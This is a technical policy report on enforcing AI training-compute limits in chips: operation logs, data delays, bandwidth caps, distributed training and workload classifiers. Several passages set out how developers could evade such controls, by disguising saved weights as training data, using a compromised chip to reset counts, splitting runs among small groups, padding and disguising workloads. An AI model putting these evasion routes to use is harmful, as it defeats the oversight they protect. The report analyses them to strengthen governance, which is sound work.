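| Event | Log of chip A | Log of chip B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
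| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

Each chip arrives at the correct total of 3,000. If A had performed 500 more operations while it waited, its own entry would be 2,500. It would keep that figure when B's older copy of the entry arrived, for a total of 3,500. If the chips instead kept only one running total each, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. In a training run, where the same chips exchange data at every step, that error would soon far exceed the real count.

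The log also lets chips count compute from earlier sessions, as long as every stage of training uses chips that keep one. When a chip exports a saved model, it can attach a signed certificate containing the log. Suppose a model has taken 6 × 10^25 operations when its owner saves it and restarts the cluster. The chips begin new sessions at zero, but they read the certificate as they load the model. After another 4 × 10^25 operations, the total reaches 10^26 and the chips can stop. The same method works for the average of four saved versions in *K2-Horizon*. The four certificates would list mostly the same sessions, so taking the largest figure for each session would count the shared training once, whereas adding the four totals would count it almost four times.

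Unlike a lifetime cap, a limit based on this log treats one large project differently from many small ones. Two jobs of 6 × 10^25 operations in the same data center have separate logs if they never exchange data. But the log includes every operation that could have influenced a result, even if it didn't, so a single message from one job to the other raises the recipient's total to 1.2 × 10^26 and its chips stop. Owners would have to prevent unrelated projects from exchanging any data and restart their chips between projects.

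A company could use the log to satisfy an auditor without revealing much. Petrie and colleagues describe devices that combine their detailed records into a claim that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, and keep the exact number secret.

### The size of the log

Besides the 12-byte count, each entry needs 16 bytes for a session number, or 32 bytes for a hash if the data came from outside. A million sources therefore take up roughly 30 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne consider insignificant compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. Each time a chip restarts, it creates a new source, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a million entries after ten sessions.

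The overhead can be much larger if chips send many small messages. In a ring of 100,000 chips that averages 10 gigabytes of gradients, each message contains only 100 kilobytes. A log with an entry for each chip is 2.8 megabytes, 28 times the size of the message it accompanies. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some chips could summarize the counts of a group. This shortens the log, but each summary must always cover the same group, because overlapping groups would cause double counting again.

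The chips also keep working while they send data, so a count attached at the start of a transfer may be out of date by the end. Petrie and Aarne propose adding an allowance for the operations that might happen during the transfer, and halting the transfer if the chip exceeds it. An H100 needs an allowance of about 4 × 10^14 operations for a one-second transfer. For 100,000 chips, this adds 4 × 10^19 operations to the total, less than a millionth of 10^26. The error doesn't grow with each message, because the recipient takes the maximum instead of adding. By comparison, the EU guidelines accept estimates of training compute that are off by up to 30%.

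No central computer has to collect the counts, so the method tolerates failures. If a chip breaks down, the others still have the last count it sent them.

### Data from outside

The log covers only operations on chips that keep logs, but every training run also needs data from outside those chips. An owner could save a half-trained model without its certificate, restart the chips and reload the model disguised as training data, so that the chips start counting compute from zero.

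A limit on the amount of data would not keep a hidden model out of the dataset, because the model would add only about 2% to the dataset's size. The 375-billion-weight model takes up 750 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, while its 15.1 trillion tokens of training text take up about 32 terabytes at 17 bits per token.

Petrie and Aarne's first remedy is an audit. The guarantee processor logs a hash of all incoming data, along with the amount of data. An auditor checks that people produced random samples of the same data, then signs the hash. If the hidden model made up 2.3% of the dataset and looked out of place, 200 random samples would have a 99% chance of including part of it. An owner could make detection less likely by disguising the weights as ordinary images or text. Developers also train on a lot of text that other models wrote, and the auditor would need to know how much compute was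 used to generate it.

The other remedy is to make the owner wait. The auditor confirms having seen the hash some time ago, without vouching for the content. The owner could also publish the hash in a public blockchain, a shared record whose past entries are very hard to change, and later prove it was there. The timestamp shows that the data existed by that date, but not how many operations went into them. It only prevents the owner from saving a model and immediately continuing to train it as if it were new.

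Petrie and Aarne consider a system that halts each job at 10^26 operations and delays outside data by three months. To reach 10^27, a developer has to divide the work into ten jobs. Petrie and Aarne count ten restarts at three months each, so the project takes at least 30 months. If the delay for the first dataset had already passed, only nine delays would remain, or 27 months.

The computing time adds to these waits. On the cluster of 100,000 H100s, ten parts of 29 days each take about nine and a half months, and the delays lengthen the project to more than three years. With a million chips, the computing would take only a month, but the waits would be just as long. A developer who wants only 2 × 10^26 operations has to wait just once, between the two parts. The delay therefore limits how fast a developer can accumulate compute rather than the total, since a patient enough developer can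 wait out a delay of any length.

An auditor's signature and a blockchain record are both outside information. A chip with a reliable clock could enforce the delay alone, by recording the hash when the owner first presents it and accepting the matching data only after three months. Each record takes only 32 bytes plus a date. New chips would have no records, so they would have to either wait three months before their first job or trust dates recorded by older chips.

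An owner might also run two clusters side by side and pass results between them as outside data. Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds may be enough to slow this down, because chips in ordinary training exchange data at every step. The guarantee processor can impose such a delay by holding the data in a buffer. A five-second delay on a full 800-gigabit-per-second connection requires a 500-gigabyte buffer, more than six times the memory of an H100. A delay of a few seconds would hinder low-communication training much less.

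Some permitted work, such as answering users' questions, needs outside data immediately. Petrie and Aarne would let in small amounts of unexplained data and keep a running total to prevent them from adding up to a large amount. But in Scher and Thiergart's example, a pod of 128 chips reads 85 kilobytes of text per second, or 7.3 gigabytes a day. At that rate, it would take in 750 gigabytes, the size of the hidden model, in a little over three months. Such a pod could clear the running total by regularly restarting and reloading its model with the certificate.

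### What belongs in the total

No one can tell from a log alone which operations the law should count. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says that the state's threshold includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The EU guidelines are meant to cover all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but they list several exceptions. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for counting nearly all the compute a developer uses in developing a model, because developers would exploit narrower definitions.

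| Activity | EU guidelines | Casper and colleagues | Per-source log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private training data, including discarded samples | Counts | Counts | Counts, except on chips that send nothing to the run |
| Training a "teacher" model whose answers the new model learns from | Does not count | Counts | Counts if the teacher's certificate is available |
| Abandoned experiments | Do not count if only people learn from them | Discarded branches count | Count only if data from those chips reach the run |
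| Safety tests | Do not count | Do not count if they only reduce risks | Count if the same session later sends data to the run |

The guidelines give the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, where all 100 count toward the total. If one chip generates all the samples, the log is correct because the chip's count includes the 90 rejected ones. But if ten chips generate ten samples each, and only one chip sends its samples on, the log omits the work of the other nine. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that work on messages that are never sent, such as failed attempts at a reasoning exercise, can go uncounted.

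The log may count too much when a model learns from a teacher model. Casper and colleagues want to include the teacher's training because a developer could otherwise make a project appear to use much less compute than it did. They cite DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from the more powerful DeepSeek-R1. Its widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the compute used to train R1. A complete log would include that compute, because it would attach the teacher's full operation count to every answer the teacher produced. But if a small model needed only 10^24 operations of its own, even one answer from a frontier-scale teacher in its training data would add 10^26 to its count, and a chip with a 10^26 limit would block its training.

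Casper and colleagues would leave freely available models and data out of the count, mainly for practical reasons. They suggest still counting anything the same developer released recently, for instance within the previous six months, because a developer could otherwise publish a half-finished model to exclude it. To apply this rule, a chip would need information about who released a file and when. They would have the developer answer such questions in an itemized report that an auditor can check. The comment in the German lobby register argues that even developers cannot separate out the compute that generated the part of a synthetic dataset they end up using.

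For reinforcement learning, Cursor used separate groups of machines to generate the model's attempts and to update its weights. The attempts would carry one group's counts to the other, and the new weights would carry the combined counts back, so the log would cover both groups without double counting. But the model also ran commands and searched the web as it worked, and the responses came from ordinary computers that keep no operation log. Those responses would count as outside data, and the model needs them before it can take its next step, so a three-month delay would make this kind of training impossible. The responses would have to fit within the small allowance for unexplained data, unless the ordinary computers had guarantee processors too.

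### Chips that keep no log

Suppose a developer trains a model for 29 days on 90,000 older chips without logs and 10,000 new chips with them. The new chips can account for 10^25 operations, a tenth of the true total. They can protect the count only by treating data from the older chips like any other outside data. If that data were delayed by even a few seconds, the two groups could hardly train together in the usual way. But the older chips could train without the new ones, performing 9 × 10^25 unlogged operations in the same 29 days.

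Petrie and colleagues limit their claims to particular hardware. A group of their devices could show that no model above a threshold has ever been trained on that group. To conclude that the owner has no such model, an inspector would also need to know about all the owner's other chips.

A compromised chip is worse than one without a log, because the other chips accept its messages as valid. It could load a saved model, discard the certificate and pass the weights to freshly restarted chips with a log that shows almost no work. Those chips have no earlier counts to check the log against. The 750 gigabytes of weights would pass through a fast network card in about eight seconds. An owner needs only one compromised chip, for a few seconds at each restart, to reset the operation count, whereas bridging fixed sets takes hundreds for the whole training run.

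## Splitting or disguising work to stay under local limits

An owner does not need a compromised chip to get around a rule that limits each chip or group separately. The owner can divide a forbidden project among enough units to keep every one of them below its limit. If the project needs *T* operations, each unit may perform *L*, and a fraction *e* of the work is still useful after the division, then:

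units needed = *T* ÷ (*L* × *e*)

Splitting work to stay under a lifetime cap adds no burden, because developers already divide large training runs among many chips. With a cap of 10^22 operations per chip, 10,000 chips can reach 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer has ten times as many chips. A limit on cluster size is harder to get around, because training split among groups of chips that exchange little data makes less progress with the same number of operations. Researchers have greatly reduced this loss since 2023.

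### Training with rare exchanges

In ordinary training, all the chips average their gradients at every step. In low-communication training, each group of chips starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on different data for many steps. The groups then average the changes in their weights, apply the average to the shared model, and start the next round from the result. If they do this every 100 steps, they send about a hundredth as much data as in ordinary training. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the average is less accurate. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this loss of quality as a tradeoff for the reduced communication.

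DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, is the best-known method of this kind. In its early tests, groups of chips training a model with 150 million weights exchanged updates once every 500 steps. A later version sends the model in parts while training continues, so the chips spend less time waiting and peak traffic is lower.

Developers also have ordinary reasons to divide a run. Glenn Lockwood's *multicluster training* notes that Google trained Gemini across multiple sites and that Nvidia now sells networking for this purpose. Several sites can also draw more electricity than one grid connection would supply. A chip that exchanges data with a distant site may therefore not be part of an attempt to break a rule.

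### The largest runs so far

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that participants trained over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens. A blockchain-based system rewarded them for the computing power they contributed. Each participant supplied at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, with an average of 17. The paper counts participants, not locations, so the number of separate sites is unclear. The table compares the run with two smaller ones.

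| Run | Weights | Groups | Steps between exchanges | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 | 100 | 82% |
| Test of Covenant's method (2025) | 8 billion | 15 | 30 | 96% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 30 | 94.5% |

Covenant's groups trained for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates. These figures measure only lost time. To check for lost quality, Lidin and colleagues compared the model with Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 2. Llama 2 trained in a data center on almost twice as much text. Covenant scored 67.1% on a broad test of exam questions, against 65.6% for Llama 2, but did worse on some other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and improvements in training data since then could hide a loss caused by the distributed method.

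Another model trained over the internet, the 40-billion-weight Consilience from 2025, scored 24.2% on the same exam questions, about what random guessing would achieve. Its training run used a different method, which sends compressed updates at every step.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison by Google. Google trained a 5-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens, once in the usual way and once across eight loosely connected groups of chips. The usual method averaged 70.1 on text tests. The grouped method averaged 69.8 and needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The two methods also performed about equally at 9 billion weights.

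In this version, no group waits for the others, so the run continues when one fails. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the eight groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training. A rule that shuts down a few chips at a time would therefore do less damage to such a run. The groups can also use different generations of chips, so an owner could combine new chips that enforce rules with older ones that don't.

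The short delays that Petrie and Aarne suggest for outside data are also less effective when exchanges are rare. A five-second delay would almost double the 6.2-second training step in the earlier Llama example, but would add only 0.4% to a Covenant round.

### Which bandwidth limits bind

A bandwidth limit works if exchanging an update takes much longer than the training between exchanges. The two times are:

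exchange time = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ link speed

training time = local steps × seconds per step

Covenant's groups sent only the largest 1/64 of the weight changes in each update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, and carried the rest over to later rounds. This averages 0.22 bits per weight, compared with 16 for an uncompressed update.

The table applies these figures to the Llama model with 405 billion weights, trained in Scher and Thiergart's pods of 128 H100s. At 6.2 seconds per step, 30 steps take about three minutes and 500 take 52 minutes. The last two columns assume compressed updates and chips that stop training during the exchange.

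| Outside link | Exchange time, uncompressed | Exchange time, compressed | Time lost with 30 local steps | Time lost with 500 local steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s | 16 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 0.1% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 Gbit/s | 1.8 hours | 89 seconds | 32% | 3% |
| 100 Mbit/s | 18 hours | 15 minutes | 83% | 22% |
| 1 Mbit/s | 75 days | 25 hours | 99.8% | 97% |

A limit of 100 Mbit/s, 4,000 times slower than a fast data center link, would still allow training with 500 local steps. Under Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 Mbit/s, the same training would take about 30 times as long as without a limit. If the pods keep training during exchanges, the 100 Mbit/s limit causes no delay, but training at 1 Mbit/s still takes about 29 times as long.

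These figures extrapolate from smaller models, and real links may need to be faster. Lidin and colleagues report upload speeds of at most 110 Mbit/s. At that speed, Covenant's two-gigabyte update would take 145 seconds to upload, but the reported time for the whole exchange is 70 seconds. The stated speed may apply to only part of each participant's connection. Participants also had to download one another's updates, so incoming traffic grew with the number of groups.

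A larger model takes longer to exchange, but each training step also takes longer, because training needs about six operations per weight for every token. The number of weights therefore cancels out of the lowest link speed that avoids waiting:

link speed = bits per weight × operations per second of the group ÷ (6 × tokens per step × local steps)

The pod of 128 chips, which processes about 130,000 tokens per step, therefore needs 29 Mbit/s with 500 local steps. A group of 16 chips works an eighth as fast, so it needs only 3.6 Mbit/s. A limit of 1 Mbit/s would slow the smaller group by a factor of less than four, so the designer would have to set a lower limit for smaller groups.

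An owner could also divide the model itself among groups. *Agora* (2026), a system for training one model on thousands of consumer devices, reduces the traffic between parts of the model about 100-fold. Scher and Thiergart assumed a reduction of that size when they estimated that such training would still be about 2,000 times slower under their limit.

### The cost of a frontier run in small groups

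In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman of MIRI estimates how much a well-funded developer would have to spend to train a large model on groups of chips too small to require registration. He assumes that each group has at most the computing power of 16 H100s, the limit in a 2025 proposal for an international agreement. The groups communicate over ordinary 100 Mbit/s internet connections, and a regulator is searching for them.

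Rahman allows the run to last up to 740 days. At today's rate of progress, a developer planning a run longer than about four and a half months would do better to start later with better hardware and software. Rahman assumes the agreement would slow progress enough to raise that limit to two years.

The simulation then subtracts several losses. Exchanging updates only occasionally wastes 2–10% of the compute, and compressing them wastes about 1%. The largest loss usually comes from averaging many copies that have learned different things, which leaves between 15% and 90% of the compute useful. Memory also limits the size of the model a small group can train. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, enough for about 91 billion weights. To use a large amount of compute on such a small model, the developer has to train it on far more text than is efficient. The last column of the table shows how much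 compute a single cluster would need to train an equally good model of a more suitable size.

| Useful operations | Groups | Hardware cost | Single-cluster run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The developer would therefore spend $3.8 billion on a model about as good as one trained in a single cluster with a fifth of the compute. Rahman considers this adjustment too harsh for models trained on only moderately more text than is efficient, because developers often do that to make a model cheaper to run. But the model in the last row trains on 51 times the efficient amount.

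The laws count all operations, including those wasted by splitting the work. In the third row, only 15% of the operations are useful, so the chips perform about 2.5 × 10^26 in total. That run would exceed a limit of 10^26, and it would cost less than an eighth as much as the run in the last row.

In the last row, pairs of groups share one model, and the slow connections apparently leave the chips idle most of the time. The run uses about 75,000 H100s for two years. In a single cluster at 40% utilization, the same chips could perform 38 times as many operations in that time.

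These costs rise sharply when bandwidth is scarce. Rahman puts the cost of reaching 10^25 useful operations at $13 million with 1 Gbit/s connections, $31 million with 100 Mbit/s, $119 million with 30 Mbit/s and $2.8 billion with 10 Mbit/s. The delay before a message arrives makes no significant difference, because sending the update takes far longer.

The estimate for 10^24 is the most reliable, because it needs only two groups and Covenant used up to 20. Covenant's total of 4.8 × 10^23 operations is about half of that threshold, but a twentieth of 10^25 and less than a hundredth of 10^26. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 groups and 16 billion weights, so the figure for 4,706 groups is much less certain. With more cautious assumptions about dividing a model among groups, the quality-adjusted compute for 2,000 groups would fall by about half. Rahman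 also assumes that the developer has enough text to avoid repeating any and that all groups finish each round at the same time.

### Registration, inspections and other countermeasures

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
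| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration based on memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman recommends the last four. Registration rules so far have been based only on computing speed, which favours older chips with a lot of memory. Fifty A100s are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, three times as much. Rahman would therefore also require registration above 1,280 gigabytes of memory. This would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run by roughly 50% and require about five times as many groups for a model of the same quality.

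More groups require more purchases, buildings and staff, so more people might report the project. But inspectors would have to visit many sites at once, because a run like Google's can survive the loss of a group. There may also be no central computer to shut down. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) describes networks whose machines coordinate directly with one another, although no training system was fully decentralized at the time.

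Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers, because sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. All four measures that Rahman recommends also depend on people or records outside the chip.

### Whether fixed sets will remain useful

Al Ramiah and colleagues are more pessimistic, warning that the effectiveness of fixed sets "may rapidly diminish". They note that Google's methods reduced the necessary bandwidth about 100-fold with little loss of quality. Rahman says fixed sets would directly block the communication that DiLoCo needs, but objects that current chips don't have them and most could not get them through an update.

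How useful fixed sets remain depends on the bandwidth limit. Training the Llama model in pods takes 131 gigabytes per second in each direction with the usual method. A 100-fold reduction still leaves 1.3 gigabytes per second, about 10,000 times Scher and Thiergart's limit. With Covenant's compression and 30 local steps, training still needs almost 500 times the limit. A looser limit, such as 1 Gbit/s, would provide much less protection.

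But the safety margin is shrinking. Scher and Thiergart allowed for a 10,000-fold reduction in communication before adding their safety factor. Combining DiLoCo's 500 local steps with Covenant's compression would reduce it about 36,000-fold, if the combination works at this scale. Designers can't make the limit much stricter, because a pod running the finished model already needs about 0.7 Mbit/s to read text at full speed. If training methods reduce communication another 45-fold, no limit could allow that speed and still slow training in pods of this size.

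Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore recommend using fixed sets only alongside measures that track or limit total compute. The logs described in the previous section could do this however rarely the groups exchange data, but low-communication training also makes it easier to include older chips that keep no log.

### Padding and irregular timing

An owner could also add meaningless calculations or vary the timing of exchanges to make a forbidden run look like something else. If meaningless calculations make up a quarter of a chip's operations, the training takes a third longer.

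Adding meaningless traffic slows training only if the connection is already busy. Rahman estimates that small groups could exceed 10^25 operations with less than 40 Mbit/s each, while the average American household can upload at 57 Mbit/s and download at 310 Mbit/s. With that much spare capacity, irregular timing would not slow the training. But under a limit of 1 Mbit/s, adding enough meaningless traffic to double the total would lengthen the Llama model's compressed exchange from 25 hours to 49.

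Someone who could observe all 34 groups in Rahman's example might notice their traffic rising and falling together. Rahman still considers traffic monitoring very weak, because encryption hides the content and owners can change the pattern. A chip applying a local rule has even less information, because it has only its own measurements, and the owner could use padding to make them match those of a permitted job. Padding doesn't help the owner under a cap on operations, because the meter also counts meaningless operations, so the chip reaches its limit sooner.

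## Telling what a workload is for

Caps on operations and cluster size restrict climate simulations, film rendering and the running of finished AI models as well as training, although the legal thresholds apply only to training. A chip that could detect training could exempt other work, and one that could detect dangerous projects could also exempt most training. Whether a chip can do either depends on how a rule defines a workload's "purpose".

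### Arithmetic, stage and end use

A workload's purpose can refer to the arithmetic the chip performs, the stage of AI work, or the end use, meaning what people do with the result. The stage can be training, inference (running a finished model) or neither. For example, a chip might multiply 16-bit matrices (the arithmetic) to fine-tune a language model (the stage) for a company that looks for new medicines (the end use).

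Arithmetic gives the clearest evidence of what a workload is for, because the chip receives every instruction it carries out. One simple sign of AI work, which Ansari mentions from a RAND analysis, is the share of instructions that multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total.

Training and inference can be told apart indirectly, by the operations the chip runs and the power it uses. During inference, data only pass forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and an optimizer update, which changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The update reads and rewrites many weights but does little arithmetic with them, so the chip's power use briefly drops.

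People often choose the end use after the computation is done. A company can train a model in May and decide in December to sell it, but no measurement the chip made in May can depend on that decision.

### How well classifiers recognize training

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones into categories. Ansari cites an accuracy of 95% at identifying AI training, based on data from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes the labelled data, which covers 3,430 jobs running ten types of neural network and includes readings of processor use, memory use and temperature. The experiments used more than 17,000 recordings from individual graphics processors, but all the processors on one job share a label, so there are far fewer independent examples. The labelled jobs also include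 only neural networks, so they can't show how often a classifier would mistake a climate simulation for AI.

Ansari considered such classifiers ready for clouds where everyone cooperates, but noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested them on deliberately disguised workloads. Researchers have since run several tests of this kind.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, to detect training. Almost half of their training runs were disguised as something else. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of an H200, where the owner's software could not falsify the reading. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds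 of non-AI work, and found that the optimizer update distinguished training best. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar sensor to check whether a chip was doing the work its owner had declared.

| Study | Signals | Data | Main result | Hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in readings, once per second | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% detected |
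| Gargiulo and Kulp | External current sensor, 10 million readings per second | 1,610 five-second recordings on one H200 | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra check for the update |
| Kimpson | External current sensor, 200,000 readings per second | 23.4 hours on one H200 | At least 99.9% of training detected | Not included |

The detection rates for the hardest disguises in the first two rows are for classifiers that had not been trained on that kind of disguise. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did better on most other disguises, averaging 92% over all 20 kinds and at least 99.6% when several chips worked together. Disguise also slowed training by 28–69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests.

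The lowest rates in Rahman and Tajdari's study came from tests in which the evader knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. They treat this as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. For a chip that enforces a rule on its own, this is much closer to the normal case, because the owner has a copy of the classifier in every chip. Even if the enclosure keeps the classifier's details secret, the owner can try different programs and see which ones the chip accepts. Once Rahman and Tajdari added examples of a disguise to the training data, the classifier detected that disguise every time. A chip already in use could get this improvement only through an update, which its owner might block.

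False alarms are also more serious without an inspector to investigate them. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.1% of the time windows that contained no training. If those errors were random, a chip that checked itself every 30 seconds and stopped at the first alarm would do permitted work for about 16 minutes on average before stopping. Requiring several alarms in a row would help with random errors, but some errors probably recur with particular programs, and an owner who needed one of those programs could hardly use the chip.

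### Checking work against a declaration

Kimpson's detector learns from recordings of the current during permitted work, so it needs no examples of training. The recordings covered an idle chip and a language model reading prompts and generating text. The detector raises an alarm when the current looks different from these recordings. During a test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among text generation, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

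An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time during ordinary non-AI work. It also flagged a training run that discarded every update and so produced no trained model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly found in a nuclear inspection. The anomaly leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

The recordings also have to be trustworthy. If the owner trains a model during recording, the detector can miss later training without any sign of a fault. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recording. A manufacturer could record some standard programs at the factory, but not programs that owners write later. Recordings from a single short session also work poorly. A detector based on them flagged 29% of the same kind of text generation on other days.

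Training is easier to detect from the power use of a whole data center than from that of one chip. In ordinary training, thousands of chips alternate together between calculating and exchanging data about once a second, so their combined power use rises and falls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a site-wide power meter and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. On a single A100, the training rhythm changed power use by only a few watts out of about 370. They caution that running a finished model on large batches of stored data may produce a similar rhythm.

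### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes the stage harder to identify because it mixes inference with training. The model generates attempts at a task through ordinary inference, even though the only purpose of those attempts is to improve the model.

Inference takes about two operations per weight for every token, and training takes about six. If the model generates *g* tokens for every token it trains on, the share of operations that go into generation is:

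generation share = 2*g* ÷ (2*g* + 6)

Generation takes 25% of the operations if a developer trains once on every attempt, and 77% if the developer generates 100 attempts of equal length and trains on the best ten. It takes up an even larger share of the chips' time, because the chips often have to wait for weights to arrive from memory.

A meter that counted only recognizable training would miss all the operations used for generation. In the second case, it would record 2.3 × 10^25 operations for a project that used 10^26, and all 10^26 would count under the EU guidelines.

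The problem is worse when separate machines generate the attempts, as in Cursor's training of its programming model. The generating chips never perform an optimizer update, so they lack the main sign of training that Gargiulo and Kulp found. They periodically receive new weights, but so do chips that serve a frequently updated model to the public. If the same chips alternate between generating and training, a classifier can recognize the training phases but may label the generation phases as inference.

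Petrie and Aarne suggest that several data sources together might reveal whether a workload is reinforcement learning. But the most informative fact is where the generated text goes next, and a chip that only generates the text can't measure that. Logs shared between chips could make it possible to trace the text to the machines that update the model. A chip acting alone would have to treat all text generation as possible training, and so would block much permitted use of AI.

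### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021, Nvidia built a rule about purpose into millions of consumer products. Gaming graphics cards were scarce, partly because people bought them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Miners earned it by repeating a set calculation, and their speed at this is called the hash rate. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the software for Nvidia's new RTX 3060 card would look for specific attributes of Ethereum's algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half when it found them. Nvidia also introduced separate products for professional miners.

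The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. In mid-March, Nvidia admitted that it had accidentally released software that removed the card's Ethereum mining limiter in some configurations, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. Nvidia later extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, according to Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* and The Block's 18 May report, *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021). Miners eventually got around most or all of the restriction, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022).

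Ethereum stopped using graphics cards for mining on 15 September 2022. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported on 13 October that Nvidia had since removed the limiter in a software release, without mentioning it in the release notes. The rule had lasted less than 20 months. In PC Gamer's test of an RTX 3080 Ti, the change raised the card's speed from 75 million to more than 103 million hashes per second.

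The limiter worked without permission from Nvidia or information about who owned the card. Nvidia wanted to favour one group of buyers over another, but the limiter detected a type of arithmetic, which was an imperfect proxy. It also slowed mining of Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with a nearly identical algorithm, but miners of some other currencies could use the card at full speed. It would also have slowed a gamer who mined Ethereum overnight.

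Ethereum mining was also an easier target than AI training because all miners had to perform the same calculation for the network to accept their results. An AI developer can change the model, the number format and the order of the steps and still end up with a useful model. O'Gara and colleagues mention that customers have connected large numbers of gaming cards to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms. Nvidia wants to prevent this use too, but the mining limiter did not affect it.

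### Declared compute graphs with spot checks

A developer could instead describe the upcoming calculation to the chip, which could check whether the description is true. Petrie and Aarne propose using a compute graph, a record of each operation and its inputs and outputs. For training, the graph would show data passing through the model, the resulting error, and an update that replaces the old weights.

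A static declaration describes the whole job in advance, so the chip can refuse forbidden work before it starts. This suits jobs with a fixed sequence of steps, but not mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through different parts of the model depending on its content. More generally, no program can predict the behaviour of every other program from its code. A dynamic declaration avoids the need for prediction by recording each operation as it happens, but the chip may discover a violation only after some of the forbidden work is done.

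The guarantee processor verifies the declaration by recomputing randomly chosen results. If a share *p* of the declared steps is false and the processor checks *k* of them, then:

chance of finding a false step = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 1% of the steps are false, 500 checks have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one. If only one step in a million is false, the chance is 0.05%. Spot checks are therefore much better at exposing a training run declared as inference than at exposing a single false claim about where some data came from. The processor must also prevent undeclared work, for example by comparing the declared operations with the chip's operation meter.

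This method can identify the stage of the work with far more certainty than a classifier, because it follows the calculations instead of their effect on power or temperature. But a single chip's graph covers only what happens between data arriving at the chip and leaving it. To show that generated text later trained a model, the graph has to cover both the machines that generated the text and the machines that trained on it. At Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 10 kilobytes per second for each chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips adds a gigabyte to the graph every second. No single chip could store it all for long, so the chips would have to check the graph jointly or reduce it to summaries.

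Petrie and Aarne consider dynamic graphs with automatic checks the most valuable research goal among the methods they compare, because this approach would protect trade secrets better than human audits and be harder to fool than classifiers. They also expect it to require substantial research. The processor has to check each result before the chip overwrites the data, without slowing down work that normally runs in parallel. Any hidden state inside the accelerator that affects a result would make the check harder.

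### Restricted programming interfaces

A chip can avoid much of this checking if it accepts only a limited set of commands from its owner. Petrie and Aarne describe a programming framework that leaves out functions needed for forbidden work. It could also require developers to enter the model's dimensions before they start, which would make a limit on model size easy to enforce.

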